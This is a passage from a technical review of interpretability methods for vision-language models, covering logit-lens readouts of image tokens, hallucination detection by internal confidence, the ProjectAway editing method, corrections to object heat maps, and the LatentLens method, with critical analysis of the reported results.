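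In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) built a detector from this idea and developed a way to edit the image tokens so that the model stops mentioning suspected hallucinations.

### Internal confidence

Jiang and colleagues define the model's internal confidence in an object o as

c_o = max over l and i of softmax(W_U h_l(k_i))_o

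where h_l(k_i) is the state of image token i after layer l. In words, they apply the logit lens to every image token after every layer, note the probability of the object's word each time, and keep the highest. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, that means 576 tokens and 32 layers, or 18,432 probabilities per word.

LLaVA's caption for a photo of a man and a girl on horseback also mentioned a dining table. The model's internal confidence was 96% for "horse", 30% for "girl" and 2.4% for "dining table". Jiang and colleagues use a 10% threshold for LLaVA, so only the table counts as a hallucination.

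Taking the maximum avoids having to choose a layer in advance, which is useful because the best layer varies between photos. It also means that an object covering a single patch can score as high as one that fills the picture. But one accidental high reading is enough to produce a high score. If each of the 18,432 readings had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold for an absent object, at least one would pass 84% of the time. The real risk is smaller because neighbouring layers and patches hold similar states, but it grows with the number of image tokens.

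When a word has several tokens, Jiang and colleagues use the highest token probability as their confidence that the object is present. If the tokeniser splits "hot dog" into "hot" and "dog", a photo of a dog will give high confidence that it contains a hot dog. They acknowledge that tokens shared between words add noise.

Internal confidence can also be too low for objects that are present. Jiang and colleagues found that the right class was among the top three predictions for 92% of patches showing toilets and 86% of those showing stop signs, but for only 0.5% of the 11,528 patches showing people. They suggest that the model represents people with more specific words, such as "skier" or "girl". This is a mild failure of the nameable-content assumption, in which a word for the content exists but the detector checks a different one. As a result, the detector will often flag "person" in a caption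 as a hallucination even when a person is present.

### How well it detects hallucinations

Jiang and colleagues tested the detector on 5,000 COCO photos captioned by LLaVA and by InstructBLIP, in which only the adapter is trained. They labelled the objects with CHAIR, which matches the words of a caption against the annotated objects in the photo. Their baseline was the probability the model assigned to an object's word when writing it.

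Internal confidence raised the mean average precision from 0.53 to 0.78 in InstructBLIP and from 0.49 to 0.60 in LLaVA, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 47% and 22%. Average precision depends on the mix of real and hallucinated objects. In a similar set of LLaVA captions from the same work, 77% of the distinct objects were real, so a random ranking would score about 0.77. Both LLaVA scores are below that, so the detection test must have used a more even mix or a different calculation. This makes its scores hard to compare with those of other studies.

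The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is easier to compare. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real object scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, and guessing gives 0.5. Park and Li measured it in their own test on 5,000 COCO photos, and so did Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5.

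| Test | Output probability | Internal confidence | Best method in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.68 (internal confidence) |
| Park and Li | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.84 (GLSim) |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 (position of the word in the caption) |

Internal confidence beat output probability in every test, by 21 points in the original and by only 6 to 9 in the others. In the original test, output probability did slightly worse than guessing, possibly because Jiang and colleagues again took the highest probability among a word's tokens. Once a model has written the beginning of a word, the rest is nearly certain, so a hallucinated word of several tokens would score as high as a real one. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only the first token.

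*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) also tested six existing methods, including internal confidence, on 1,000 COCO photos with the same LLaVA model. An attention-based method did best, with an AUROC of 0.749, so internal confidence scored no higher than that. Park and Li measured 0.69 for internal confidence on Objects365, which has 365 object classes instead of COCO's 80. This was lower than on COCO, but higher than the score of every other existing method they tried on this model.

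A word's position in the caption predicts hallucinations better than internal confidence does (last row of the table), even though position contains no information about the photo. Across six models, Chen and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.797 for position and 0.762 for internal confidence. They suggest this is because captions usually start with large, obvious objects and end with small ones that the model is more likely to get wrong.

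Chen and colleagues then showed that several other detectors partly measure an object's position in the caption. When they deleted the sentences before an object, the scores of two attention-based detectors changed much as its position did. Deleting these sentences can't affect internal confidence, because image tokens can't attend to the caption.

Two more of their experiments favour internal confidence. In the first, they replaced the photo with a plain grey picture but kept the original caption. Internal confidence fell to chance or below, as it should, while the attention-based detectors hardly changed in LLaVA 1.5 13B. In the second, they asked this model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, which moved hallucinations towards the start of the caption. The attention-based detectors then did little better than chance, and internal confidence overtook them.

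Adding internal confidence to a classifier that combined position, attention and similarity scores also raised its area under the precision-recall curve from 0.61 to 0.66 on LLaVA 1.5 13B. So internal confidence does measure something about the picture, even though it is a mediocre detector by itself.

### When the image tokens are wrong

Internal confidence compares the caption with the image tokens, which can themselves be wrong. In another of Park and Li's examples, a model mentions a handbag that isn't there, probably because the leather seat of a motorcycle looks like one. If the image encoder represents the seat as a handbag, the lens may well return "handbag" and confirm the mistake.

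Chen and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by giving models a grey picture and the caption up to the hallucinated word. If the model still predicted that word, they classed the hallucination as language-based. On these errors, internal confidence and the four other detectors that use internal states all beat output probability by at least 0.12 in area under the precision-recall curve. On hallucinations that depended on the photo, these detectors had no consistent advantage.

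*Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) describes a similar split. Some hallucinations disappear when the researchers mask the region the model attended to, which suggests that the region looked like the object. Others persist, apparently because the object usually occurs in such scenes. The paper also found that real and hallucinated objects receive equally strong attention in the middle and late layers, but the attended patches decode to the object's word only when the object is real. The paper's detector therefore applies the lens to those patches instead of searching the whole image and every layer.

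Park and Li use the lens only to choose patches. They take the 32 patches where the lens gives the object's word the highest probability, then measure how similar the states of these patches are to the state of the word in the caption. This gave an AUROC of 0.788 on LLaVA, compared with 0.729 for internal confidence. Choosing the patches by attention gave 0.663. So the lens is good at finding the relevant part of a picture, even though its highest probability is an unreliable measure of whether the object is there. GLSim adds a second similarity score, between the caption word and the last token of the prompt, which raises the AUROC to 0.837.

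Others have changed the readout or where they apply it. *Instruction Lens Score* (2026) computes internal confidence from the instruction tokens, which can attend to the whole image. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2024) drops the unembedding matrix and compares middle-layer states directly, partly to cover actions and written text as well as objects. For objects, it isn't clear that this is better than internal confidence. Park and Li measured a gain of 2.5 points on COCO and a loss of 5.5 on Objects365, both with LLaVA 1.5 7B, while Chen and colleagues found an average loss of 3 points over their six models.

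### Outlining objects

Jiang and colleagues also used the probabilities to outline objects. For each of LLaVA's 576 patches, they took the highest probability of the object's name over all layers, then applied a threshold to separate the object from the background. When a name had several tokens, this time they averaged over them. LLaVA supplied the name, so the method needed no labels.

| Method on ImageNet-segmentation | Correct pixels | Overlap with the true outline (mIoU) | Mean average precision |
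|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in CLIP | 69.8% | 45.2% | 77.3% |
| Text-based decomposition of CLIP | 75.6% | 53.6% | 80.2% |
| Attention in LLaVA | 67.3% | 39.3% | 74.0% |
| Internal confidence in LLaVA | 76.2% | 54.3% | 79.9% |

The lens clearly beats LLaVA's attention, which agrees with Park and Li's results on choosing patches. But it does about as well as the decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues, which uses the same CLIP encoder without any language model. The encoder had evidently located the objects already, and LLaVA's language model preserved their positions without making the outlines much sharper. (Heat maps of this kind can also contain distortions that have nothing to do with the object.)

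### Subtracting a word from the image tokens

The editing method, ProjectAway, changes the image tokens at one layer and leaves the text tokens unchanged. It removes "dining table" from a caption as follows.

1. Pass the words "dining table" through the language model and save the state of the last token at a chosen layer. Call this vector t.
2. Run the model on the photo. At another chosen layer, compute the dot product k · t for the state k of each image token.
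3. If the product is positive, replace k with k − α (k · t / ‖t‖²) t. Otherwise leave k unchanged.
4. Let the model continue from the edited states and write a new caption.

The weight α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose that k = (3, 1) and t = (1, 0), so the first number in k measures how much "table" the state contains. With α = 1, the result is (0, 1), which contains no "table". Jiang and colleagues use α = 3.5 for LLaVA, which gives (−7.5, 1), so the state points away from "table" two and a half times as strongly as it pointed towards it before. For InstructBLIP they use α = 1.5, which gives (−1.5, 1).

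In the toy example, the larger edit more than doubles the length of the state. In a real model, the direction of one word usually makes up much less of a state. If the cosine similarity between k and t is 0.2, the edit with α = 3.5 makes the state only 10% longer. Very high weights still make the captions nonsensical and remove both real and hallucinated objects from them.

Jiang and colleagues used 500 photos to choose the layers and weights, and ruled out settings that reduced the number of real objects. For LLaVA, editing layer 19 with a word vector from layer 21 worked best. This fits the knockout experiments in the previous section, where blocking the last position's access to the object did the most damage in layers 15 to 24. For InstructBLIP, layers 1 and 2 worked best, and most other combinations lost real objects.

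They then edited the captions of 5,000 photos, using the annotations to identify hallucinated objects. The table shows how often the targeted object disappeared.

| Target | Model | One object at a time | All such objects together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects | InstructBLIP | 83.3% | 74.3% |
| Hallucinated objects | LLaVA | 86.0% | 72.8% |
| Real objects | InstructBLIP | 16.2% | 15.0% |
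| Real objects | LLaVA | 6.9% | 8.3% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because they are only weakly present in the image tokens. This is plausible, since the model's internal confidence in them is also lower. However, almost any change to the model's states might remove a hallucinated object, such as a table, from the caption, because little supports mentioning it in the first place. Editing with the vector of an unrelated word and counting how many hallucinated tables still disappear would measure this effect.

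The reversal also makes the result harder to interpret. If α = 1 were enough, we could say that the model mentioned a table only because of the "table" content in the image tokens. But α = 3.5 adds a strong signal *against* a table, which could suppress the word even if the hallucination came entirely from the language model's learned association between parties and tables.

Removing an object from a caption also changes the rest of the caption. When Jiang and colleagues removed all of LLaVA's hallucinated objects together, their total number fell only 23%, from 4,372 to 3,348. If 72.8% of the original hallucinations disappeared, about 1,190 remained, and the other 2,160 or so were new. The number of real objects hardly changed. The edit does seem specific to its target, though, because subtracting the vectors of *real* objects slightly increased the number of hallucinations, to 4,583.

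The annotations are not available in practice, so Jiang and colleagues combined the two methods, using internal confidence to pick the objects and ProjectAway to remove them. They set the thresholds high enough to flag some real objects too, because captions usually still mention those after the edit. They compared the results on 500 new photos with beam search, which keeps several candidate captions and picks the most probable one, and with OPERA, which adds a penalty during generation to discourage hallucinations.

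| Model | Method | Hallucinated objects | Captions with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Beam search | 564 | 53.4% |
| InstructBLIP | OPERA | 472 | 45.6% |
| InstructBLIP | ProjectAway | 419 | 43.8% |
| LLaVA | Beam search | 583 | 52.4% |
| LLaVA | OPERA | 462 | 44.8% |
| LLaVA | ProjectAway | 444 | 42.0% |

(The paper labels the percentages in the last column as the share of *objects* that are hallucinated. Its other results for the same models put that share near 15% and the share of captions above 50%, so the two labels are almost certainly swapped.)

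The number of hallucinated objects fell by 25.7% in InstructBLIP and 23.8% in LLaVA compared with beam search, but by only 18% and 17% compared with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In LLaVA, the method produced only 18 fewer hallucinated objects than OPERA. On two newer models, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 23.8% to 17.2% (LLaVA-NeXT) and from 9.2% to 6.6% (Cambrian-1), and the captions still mentioned the same share of the real objects.

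### Correct information that the model doesn't use

These detectors work because captions and image tokens can disagree, as when the model writes "table" although its image tokens barely support the word. The same disagreement occurs when the image tokens contain the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. Veikherman and colleagues used a probe called VELens to obtain the 84% figure for LLaVA's errors given in the previous section.

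VELens uses ranks instead of probabilities. For the question "What is the color of the car?", it applies the logit lens to the patches inside the car's annotated outline. At each patch and layer, it computes the share of competing words that rank below the correct word. Suppose that "yellow" ranks 300th in the vocabulary, "red" 2,000th and "blue" 150th. With only these three colours, the score for "yellow" is 1/2, because it outranks "red" but not "blue". Internal confidence would be close to zero for all three, because none ranks near the top.

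Averaging the scores over the patches then gives one number per layer. A logistic regression trained on objects with known attributes converts these numbers into a yes or no. A separate probe checks whether the model has located the object, and an error counts as "encoded but unused" only if both results are yes.

Veikherman and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.6 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 6,074 photos, with questions about 11 colours, 15 materials and 5 shapes. On LLaVA, VELens recognised the right attribute with an AUROC of 0.97 for both colour and material, and 0.91 for shape. Internal confidence, limited to the same patches, reached 0.79 for colour, 0.83 for material and 0.64 for shape. Most of the information about attributes therefore does not appear as a high probability for the right word.

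For Qwen's errors, the probe found the right answer in the image tokens less often than for LLaVA's, in 70.0% of cases. Since a probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each photo and ran the probe again. Let m be the share of errors where the probe finds nothing in the original photo, and m′ the share where it finds nothing in the noisy one. Then

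share of errors with encoded information ≥ 1 − m / m′

For LLaVA, m is 15.6%, and the reported lower bound of 77.5% on encoded information implies that m′ is about 69%. If the information were missing, the probe should find nothing at least as often as it does with noise, so at least 69% of the time. It found nothing for only 15.6% of all errors, so the information can be missing in at most 15.6/69, or about 22.5%, of them. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%.

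The bound depends on that assumption about the probe, which is hard to check. Noise makes a photo unlike anything in the probe's training data, whereas a photo that the model misreads may still contain cues that lead the probe to output "yes". For example, a fire hydrant is a cue for "red" even if its colour is unclear.

The probe could also count the right colour as encoded even when the image tokens favour the wrong one. If "green" ranked first and "red" second among the 11 colours at every patch of a red traffic light, "red" would still score about 0.9. Counting only errors where the right word outranks the model's actual answer would be more convincing.

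Some of the errors may come from the labels. The researchers merged the dataset's attributes into broad groups, so that beige counts as white and octagonal as triangular. A model that calls a beige sofa brown is therefore marked wrong, even if it used the visual information correctly. The probe has an advantage because it was trained on these groupings, while the model received only the list of options.

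Even if these problems lowered the estimate considerably, a readable concept would still be weak evidence that the model uses it, as with the number words in the apple photo. To measure how strong the evidence is, we would also need the probe's detection rate on questions the model answers correctly. If that rate were also close to 84%, finding the right colour in the image tokens would barely help us predict whether the model will name it.

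Veikherman and colleagues ran one causal test, in which they increased the attention from the question's tokens to the object's patches in every layer, multiplying its weight by about 7.4 before normalisation. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the right answer and 12% of those where it hadn't, but made just under 5% of the correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates suggests that the probe detects something the model can use. But about three quarters of the errors where the probe had found the right answer remained, so either the model needs more than extra attention to use the information, or the probe overestimates how often the information is encoded.

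## Why object heat maps go wrong and how they are corrected

A heat map shows how probable a chosen word is at each image token's position in a picture. To make one for "cat" in LLaVA 1.5, researchers apply the logit lens to each of the 576 image tokens and record the probability of "cat". They arrange these probabilities in the same 24-by-24 grid as the image patches, enlarge the grid to the size of the photo, and colour higher values more warmly. They use either the values from a single layer or, as Jiang and colleagues did to outline objects, each token's highest value across all layers.

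Heat maps usually scale their colours to the range of values in each picture. If the values in a photo without a cat run from 0.0001 to 0.001, the patch with 0.001 looks as hot as a patch with 0.9 in a photo of a cat, so the colours alone can't show whether the object is there. One extreme value can also make every other patch look cold.

### Content that leaves its patch

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) reports that heat maps often work badly, especially in models newer than LLaVA, such as Qwen2.5-VL. In the paper's segmentation test, however, Qwen's maps scored slightly higher than LLaVA's. The paper argues that attention mixes image tokens with text tokens, so a patch's content spreads into the text tokens and the patch's own token loses its connection to that part of the image.

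This can't be quite right for models that place the image before the question, because information from the question never reaches the image tokens. Text tokens attend to the image tokens, but attention copies content without deleting the original. Image tokens can still take in content from earlier patches, and later layers can overwrite what a patch held.

A simpler cause is that the image tokens' last-layer states don't affect the answer, so ordinary training does nothing to keep them readable.

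Esmaeilkhani and Latecki add a loss that does. For a word such as "cat", it is

L = average of −log p over the object's patches + average of −log(1 − p) over all other patches

where p is the probability of "cat" that the logit lens returns at the last layer. If p is 1% everywhere, the first term is 4.6 and the second 0.01. Raising p to 90% on the cat's patches cuts the first term to 0.1. The total training loss is the ordinary loss plus 0.5 times L.

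Training treats every patch that overlaps an object's bounding box as part of the object, so the target for a patch of sofa inside a cat's box is also "cat". For "a woman in a blue shirt", every patch in the box has three targets: "woman", "blue" and "shirt". Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the loss is lowest when each is a third.

The table gives RefCOCO and VQAv2 results for two 7-billion-parameter models, each fine-tuned with and without the extra loss. RefCOCO is a set of photos with phrases that each refer to one object, and VQAv2 is a general test of questions about pictures.

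| Test | Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the heat map's outline with the object | LLaVA 1.5 | 59.4% | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 63.2% | 65.1% | 71.2% |
| Correct boxes when the model writes the coordinates | LLaVA 1.5 | 52.9% | 53.2% | 54.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 90.1% | 90.6% | 91.5% |
| VQAv2 | LLaVA 1.5 | 78.8% | 78.9% | 79.0% |
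| | Qwen2.5-VL | 80.5% | 80.6% | 80.9% |

The extra loss does not appear to reduce ordinary performance. Scores rose slightly on VQAv2 and on GQA, a harder test of the same kind. But both tests use short answers, so they would not detect damage to long descriptions. The method also requires box labels and retraining, and the maps remain poor in crowded scenes, such as pictures filled with people.

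The loss must suppress related words such as "kitten" to some extent, because the probabilities at a patch add up to 1. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki write that it doesn't, but they acknowledge this problem in a later paper, which replaces probabilities with angles.

### Long vectors

The later paper, *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026), mainly addresses a different distortion. The dot product of a state with a word's row in the unembedding matrix depends on the state's length as well as its direction. Suppose the row for "cat" has length 1. A background patch whose state has length 100 and cosine similarity 0.1 to "cat" scores 100 × 0.1 = 10. A patch on the cat whose state has length 10 and similarity 0.8 scores only 10 × 0.8 = 8.

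The softmax pushes the probabilities for long vectors closer to 0% or 100%. If "dog" is the only competing word and has a similarity of 0.05 to the background patch and 0.6 to the cat patch, "cat" gets 99% on the background and 88% on the cat. If the similarity between "dog" and the background patch were 0.15 instead, "cat" would get less than 1% there.

Image tokens differ greatly in length. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured an average length of 40, with a standard deviation of 46, for image tokens entering LLaVA 1.5's language model, compared with an average of about 1 for text tokens. The spread among image tokens matters most for a heat map, because the map compares patches with each other. *See What You Are Told* (2025) also describes image tokens that attract attention at the same places whatever the word, although they are unrelated to it. These tokens have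 extremely large values in a few dimensions, much like the register tokens of image encoders.

The remedy is to use the cosine similarity itself as the score:

relevance = (u · h) / (‖u‖ ‖h‖)

where u is the word's row and h is the image token's last-layer state. The two patches in the example now score 0.1 and 0.8. For a phrase, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki average the rows of its main words. They also set negative values to zero and smooth the map slightly.

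On RefCOCO, this raised the overlap for the original Qwen2.5-VL from 63.2% to 66.2%. On ImageNet-S50, which has outlined objects from 50 classes, it raised the overlap from 28.8% to 36.9%. Some of the gain may come from the smoothing.

Length can also affect a state's direction, and changing how the lens reads the state cannot undo this. If a layer adds an update of length 10 at right angles to a state of length 10, the state turns by 45 degrees. The same update turns a state of length 100 by only about 6 degrees. Image tokens with long states may therefore stay closer to the direction they had when they entered the language model, at which point the vocabulary is a poor guide to their content.

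Li and colleagues found that image tokens change direction more slowly than text tokens in several models, though not in Ovis 2.5, where the lengths are 64 and 1.4. When they added a normalisation after the adapter and retrained a model based on Llama 3.2 3B, its average score on nine benchmarks rose from 59.0 to 62.0. They examined the effect on attention but not on logit-lens heat maps.

### The missing normalisation

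The final normalisation largely protects the model's own output head from differences in length. In many language models, the formula for this step is

norm(h) = w ⊙ h / √(mean of the squared entries of h)

where w is a learned vector that rescales each dimension. Before this rescaling, every state of 4,096 numbers has a length of √4096 = 64. The background patch in the example would then score 6.4 and the cat patch 51.2, so the cat would come out ahead without any new method.

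Published formulas for vision-language models often leave out the normalisation step. Both papers by Esmaeilkhani and Latecki multiply the state directly by the unembedding matrix, as do Jiang and colleagues, Krojer and colleagues and *When Language Overwrites Vision*. The formula may be shorthand for what the code does, since some libraries return last-layer states that are already normalised.

The reported lengths aren't enough to tell whether the states were normalised. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki estimate that about 95% of the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL have a last-layer length of at most 150, and they show a tail of longer ones. The model's states have 3,584 numbers, so normalised states would all have a length of about 60 before the rescaling by w. Either these states were not normalised, or w brought back some of the differences in length.

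The row for "cat" has the same length at every patch, so if w treated all dimensions alike, a map of cosine similarities would look identical to a map of normalised scores before the softmax. Much of the advantage of cosine similarity may therefore come from restoring the normalisation that the formula had dropped, and the rest from dropping the softmax. Comparing it with a properly normalised logit lens, with and without the softmax, would show how much each change contributes and would need no training.

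### Training with angles

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also turn the angle into a training loss. For an angle α between an image token's state and the word's row, the penalty is

q(α) = (cos m − cos(α + m)) / (1 + cos m)

with a margin m of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The penalty is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, about 0.25 at a cosine similarity of 0.8, and 0.72 at right angles. The loss adds the average of q over the object's patches to the average of 1 − q over the rest. Without the margin, the pull towards the word would fade as the angle became small. This time the object's patches come from its outline instead of a box, which leaves out most of the sofa.

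Training Qwen2.5-VL with this loss raised the overlap on RefCOCO from 66.2% to 73.4%, compared with 66.8% for ordinary fine-tuning and 67.9% for the loss without the margin. On ImageNet-S50, the overlap rose from 36.9% to 57.4%. It also rose from 33.5% to 51.6% for the 24 classes with no counterpart among COCO's object categories, so the model did more than memorise the words it was trained on. The VQAv2 score rose from 80.5% to 81.2%, again with no sign that the training harmed performance.

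### Commas and articles

Even a correctly normalised lens often returns punctuation or function words. *When Language Overwrites Vision* attributes this to a few directions that all kinds of text share, and removes them as follows.

1. Collect the vectors of captions from the training data and compute their average, m.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors vary most. The top directions are nearly the same for different text datasets, which suggests that they don't depend on the topic.
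3. For each image token v and each of the top directions k, subtract ((v − m) · k) k from v.

In a toy example with two numbers per state, k is (1, 0) and m is (4, 0). The row for the comma is (1, 0) and the row for "bench" is (0, 2). A patch with the state (9, 3) scores 9 for the comma and 6 for "bench". Step 3 replaces the patch's component along the text direction, 9, with the average, 4. The new state, (4, 3), scores 4 for the comma and still 6 for "bench".

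This deviation distorts a heat map. If two patches both score 6 for "bench", but the first scores 4 for the comma and the second scores 9, the softmax gives "bench" 88% at the first patch and 5% at the second. If the comma scored the same everywhere, it would dim the whole map evenly and the bench would still stand out.

The paper's examples of clearer readouts, such as "bench" in place of a comma, come from 11 patches in four pictures, read in layers 26 to 28. The paper does not report how many patches improve across a dataset.

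The commas may also have another cause, since the logit lens tends to return the *next* token. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, it returned "es" and "potato" for a patch showing the written word "couch". A comma or "and" on a bench patch could be the language model's prediction of what follows "bench".

The effect on the model's answers is easier to measure. The table shows the results of removing the directions while the model was running, without any training. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture.

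| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before | After | LLaVA 1.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with a hallucinated object | 35.2% | 29.8% | 52.8% | 45.6% |
| Real objects that the captions mention | 67.1% | 67.5% | 77.9% | 75.1% |
| Correct answers on POPE | 87.3% | 88.4% | 82.8% | 83.8% |

LLaVA's captions mentioned fewer real objects than before, and fewer than with any of the four competing methods tested. Part of its drop in hallucinations may therefore come from more cautious captions, but this doesn't explain Qwen's improvement. The researchers varied the number of directions and the layer, but a further test that removes random directions would show whether the *text* directions are responsible.

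They also fine-tuned the adapter with the top two directions removed from its output. The resulting captions scored 1.7 to 3.5 points higher than after standard fine-tuning, on a 100-point scale of how well they matched human-written ones.

### When readability becomes the target

These remedies differ in what they change, and so in what the corrected map can show.

| Remedy | What it changes | What the new map describes |
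|---|---|---|
| Final normalisation or cosine similarity | Only the reading | The original model |
| Removing text directions during a run | The states and the answers, but not the weights | The original weights running on altered states |
| Either of the two training losses | The weights | A different model |

Researchers could also subtract the text directions from a copy of the state and let the model continue from the original, so that the removal changes only the reading.

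Readable image tokens in LLaVA were a finding because nobody had trained them to match words. After training with either loss, a sharp map mainly shows that the training worked, and it doesn't show whether the original model's image tokens were readable. For example, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report that their first loss tripled the ratio of a word's average score inside the object's box to its average over the whole picture, which is close to what the loss directly rewards.

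A model could even satisfy such a loss with last-layer labels that it never uses. The training evidently did more than this, since it also changed the models' behaviour. LLaVA's median error in pointing to the centre of an object was 13.0 pixels after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.2 with the first loss. But the box labels gave the model information that ordinary fine-tuning lacked, and another way of using them might have helped as much. The maps also improved far more than the boxes the model writes. For LLaVA, the overlap of the outlines rose by 8.4 points, while the share of correct boxes rose by about one point.

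Esmaeilkhani and Latecki tested whether Qwen2.5-VL uses the patches that its map highlights. They replaced the most relevant patches, as many as the object covers, with an average patch, and the share of correct boxes fell from 91.8% to 77.4%. Replacing random patches lowered it only to 87.6%. However, 91.8% is the model's score after training with angles, while the original scores 90.1%, so the test seems to support the maps of the retrained model. The same test on the original would show whether its maps are as reliable.

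A clearer map is also weak evidence that a method helps when the training target is the answer instead of the map. Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, trained a small module that adds information about object classes to LLaVA's image tokens. On questions about unusual objects in traffic, the model's score rose from 46.5 to 72.8 out of 100. They then used the logit lens to show that the image tokens on a bus point more strongly to "bus" than before. This is roughly what one would expect, since the module adds class vectors learned from pictures and names of the objects, so the higher score is much better evidence that the module helps.

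## LatentLens: comparing image tokens with words in context

The corrections in the previous section still compare image tokens with the rows of the unembedding matrix. Training fitted those rows to the model's output, so there is little reason to expect image tokens in early layers to resemble them. LatentLens, a method by Krojer and colleagues, instead compares image tokens with the states that the same language model produces when it processes ordinary captions. It finds fitting words for far more image tokens than the logit lens does, although the test was lenient.

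### A common scheme for three lenses

Krojer and colleagues define a lens by three choices: a set of labelled reference vectors, a score for how similar a state is to each of them, and the number k of labels to return. For a state h and reference vectors r_1 to r_n, the lens computes

s_j = f(h, r_j)

for every j and returns the labels with the k highest scores.

| Lens | Reference vectors | Score | Label |
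|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | Rows of the input embedding matrix | Cosine similarity | Vocabulary token |
| Logit lens | Rows of the unembedding matrix | Dot product | Vocabulary token |
| LatentLens | States of words inside captions, from eight layers | Cosine similarity | A word with its caption |

EmbeddingLens uses the vectors that words have when they enter the language model, a natural choice because image tokens from the adapter enter at the same point. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) uses the method under the name EmbedLens and gives another reason for it. When the logit lens returns "dog" in a later layer, the content could come from the image encoder and the adapter, or the language model could have added it. At the input, the content can come only from the encoder and the adapter.

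Both of these lenses use one vector per vocabulary token, but a word's vector changes inside the model as the layers add context. Suppose the input embedding of "clocks" is (1, 0) and that of "hair" is (0, 1). In a caption about a tower, the vector for "clocks" has become (3, 4) by layer 8. If the image token for a clock face is also (3, 4), its cosine similarity is 0.6 to the embedding of "clocks" and 0.8 to that of "hair", so EmbeddingLens returns "hair". LatentLens compares the image token with the vectors of words in context, so it finds the layer-8 vector for "clocks", with a similarity of 1.

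### From captions to a readout

For a patch that shows part of a church tower, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pass 2.99 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated pictures, through the language model. One of them is "stone tower with gold clocks".
2. Save the state of each token at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and at two layers near the end. Keep at most 20 states per vocabulary token and layer.
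3. Run the vision-language model on the picture and take the patch's state at any layer.
4. Compute its cosine similarity to all the saved states, from all eight layers, and return the five closest with their captions.

The closest state might be the one for "clocks" in the caption from step 1. If the match is only a piece of a word, the caption supplies the rest, so "b", "elf" and "ry" become "belfry".

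The state of "clocks" can reflect the words before it, "stone tower with gold", but not any words after it. In one match from the paper, "beef" in "the sign reads dried beef king", the word "king" did not affect the saved state, so it gives no information about the patch. Krojer and colleagues checked 50 readouts whose word fitted the patch. The words before it improved the description in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and were misleading in 8%.

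Each language model needs its own index. Building one takes about 13 hours, including two hours of GPU time for the captions, and the index takes up 26 GB. Searching it then takes about 29 milliseconds per picture.

### Results on fifteen models

Krojer and colleagues trained nine of their 15 models themselves. They paired each of three language models (OLMo 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINOv2), froze both, and trained only the adapter on the task of writing long captions. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA 1.5.

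For each of the nine models, the researchers took 100 patches from 100 pictures and read them at nine layers. They then gave GPT-5 the picture, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the top five words from one lens. GPT-5 could accept a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (a related idea) or global (visible elsewhere in the picture). A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 accepted at least one of its five words. The researchers also labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.68.

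LatentLens made 68% of image tokens interpretable on average across all models and layers, compared with 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for the logit lens. A tuned lens trained on image positions did not help, although *VisLens* (2026) shows examples where such a lens decodes early image tokens to words like "pants" and "trousers".

The older lenses' results depend heavily on the language model. In the nine controlled models, EmbeddingLens made 34% to 62% of the tokens interpretable with OLMo, but fewer than 20% with Qwen2. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the lower layers of every model. LatentLens mostly scored between 60% and 85% at all layers.

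The finished models varied more:

| Model | Interpretable with LatentLens, average over layers |
|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 86% |
| Molmo-72B | 78% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B | 55% to 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B and LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 33% to 35% |

These six average about 58%, which implies about 75% for the nine controlled models. Krojer and colleagues attribute Molmo's high scores to its language model, which they say is OLMo, but Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B both use Qwen2. A more likely reason is that Molmo's developers trained it on the same collection of captions that Krojer and colleagues used for their nine models.

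The most surprising result is that DINOv2's image tokens were about as interpretable as the other encoders', even though DINOv2 learned from images alone. With Llama 3, 77.4% of DINOv2's tokens and 62.3% of SigLIP's were interpretable. But the DINOv2 models wrote much worse captions, averaging 4.4 on a 10-point scale, compared with 6.8 for the CLIP and SigLIP models. A high share of interpretable tokens therefore doesn't mean that a model describes images well.

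The adapter learned from captions, and its three layers could have supplied much of the link to words, so vision and language may not arrive at the same structure independently. Training a purely linear adapter for DINOv2 would help settle this. Krojer and colleagues trained one only for OLMo with CLIP, where the score barely changed.

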